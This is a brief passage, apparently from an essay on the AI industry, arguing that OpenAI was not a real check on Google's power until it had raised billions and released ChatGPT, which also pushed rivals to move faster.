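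The case that OpenAI checked Google's power is also weak for the early years. At the end of 2018, even Musk did not think OpenAI was a serious counterweight. It became one only after it had raised billions of dollars and released ChatGPT, and that was also when it did the most to make its rivals move faster.
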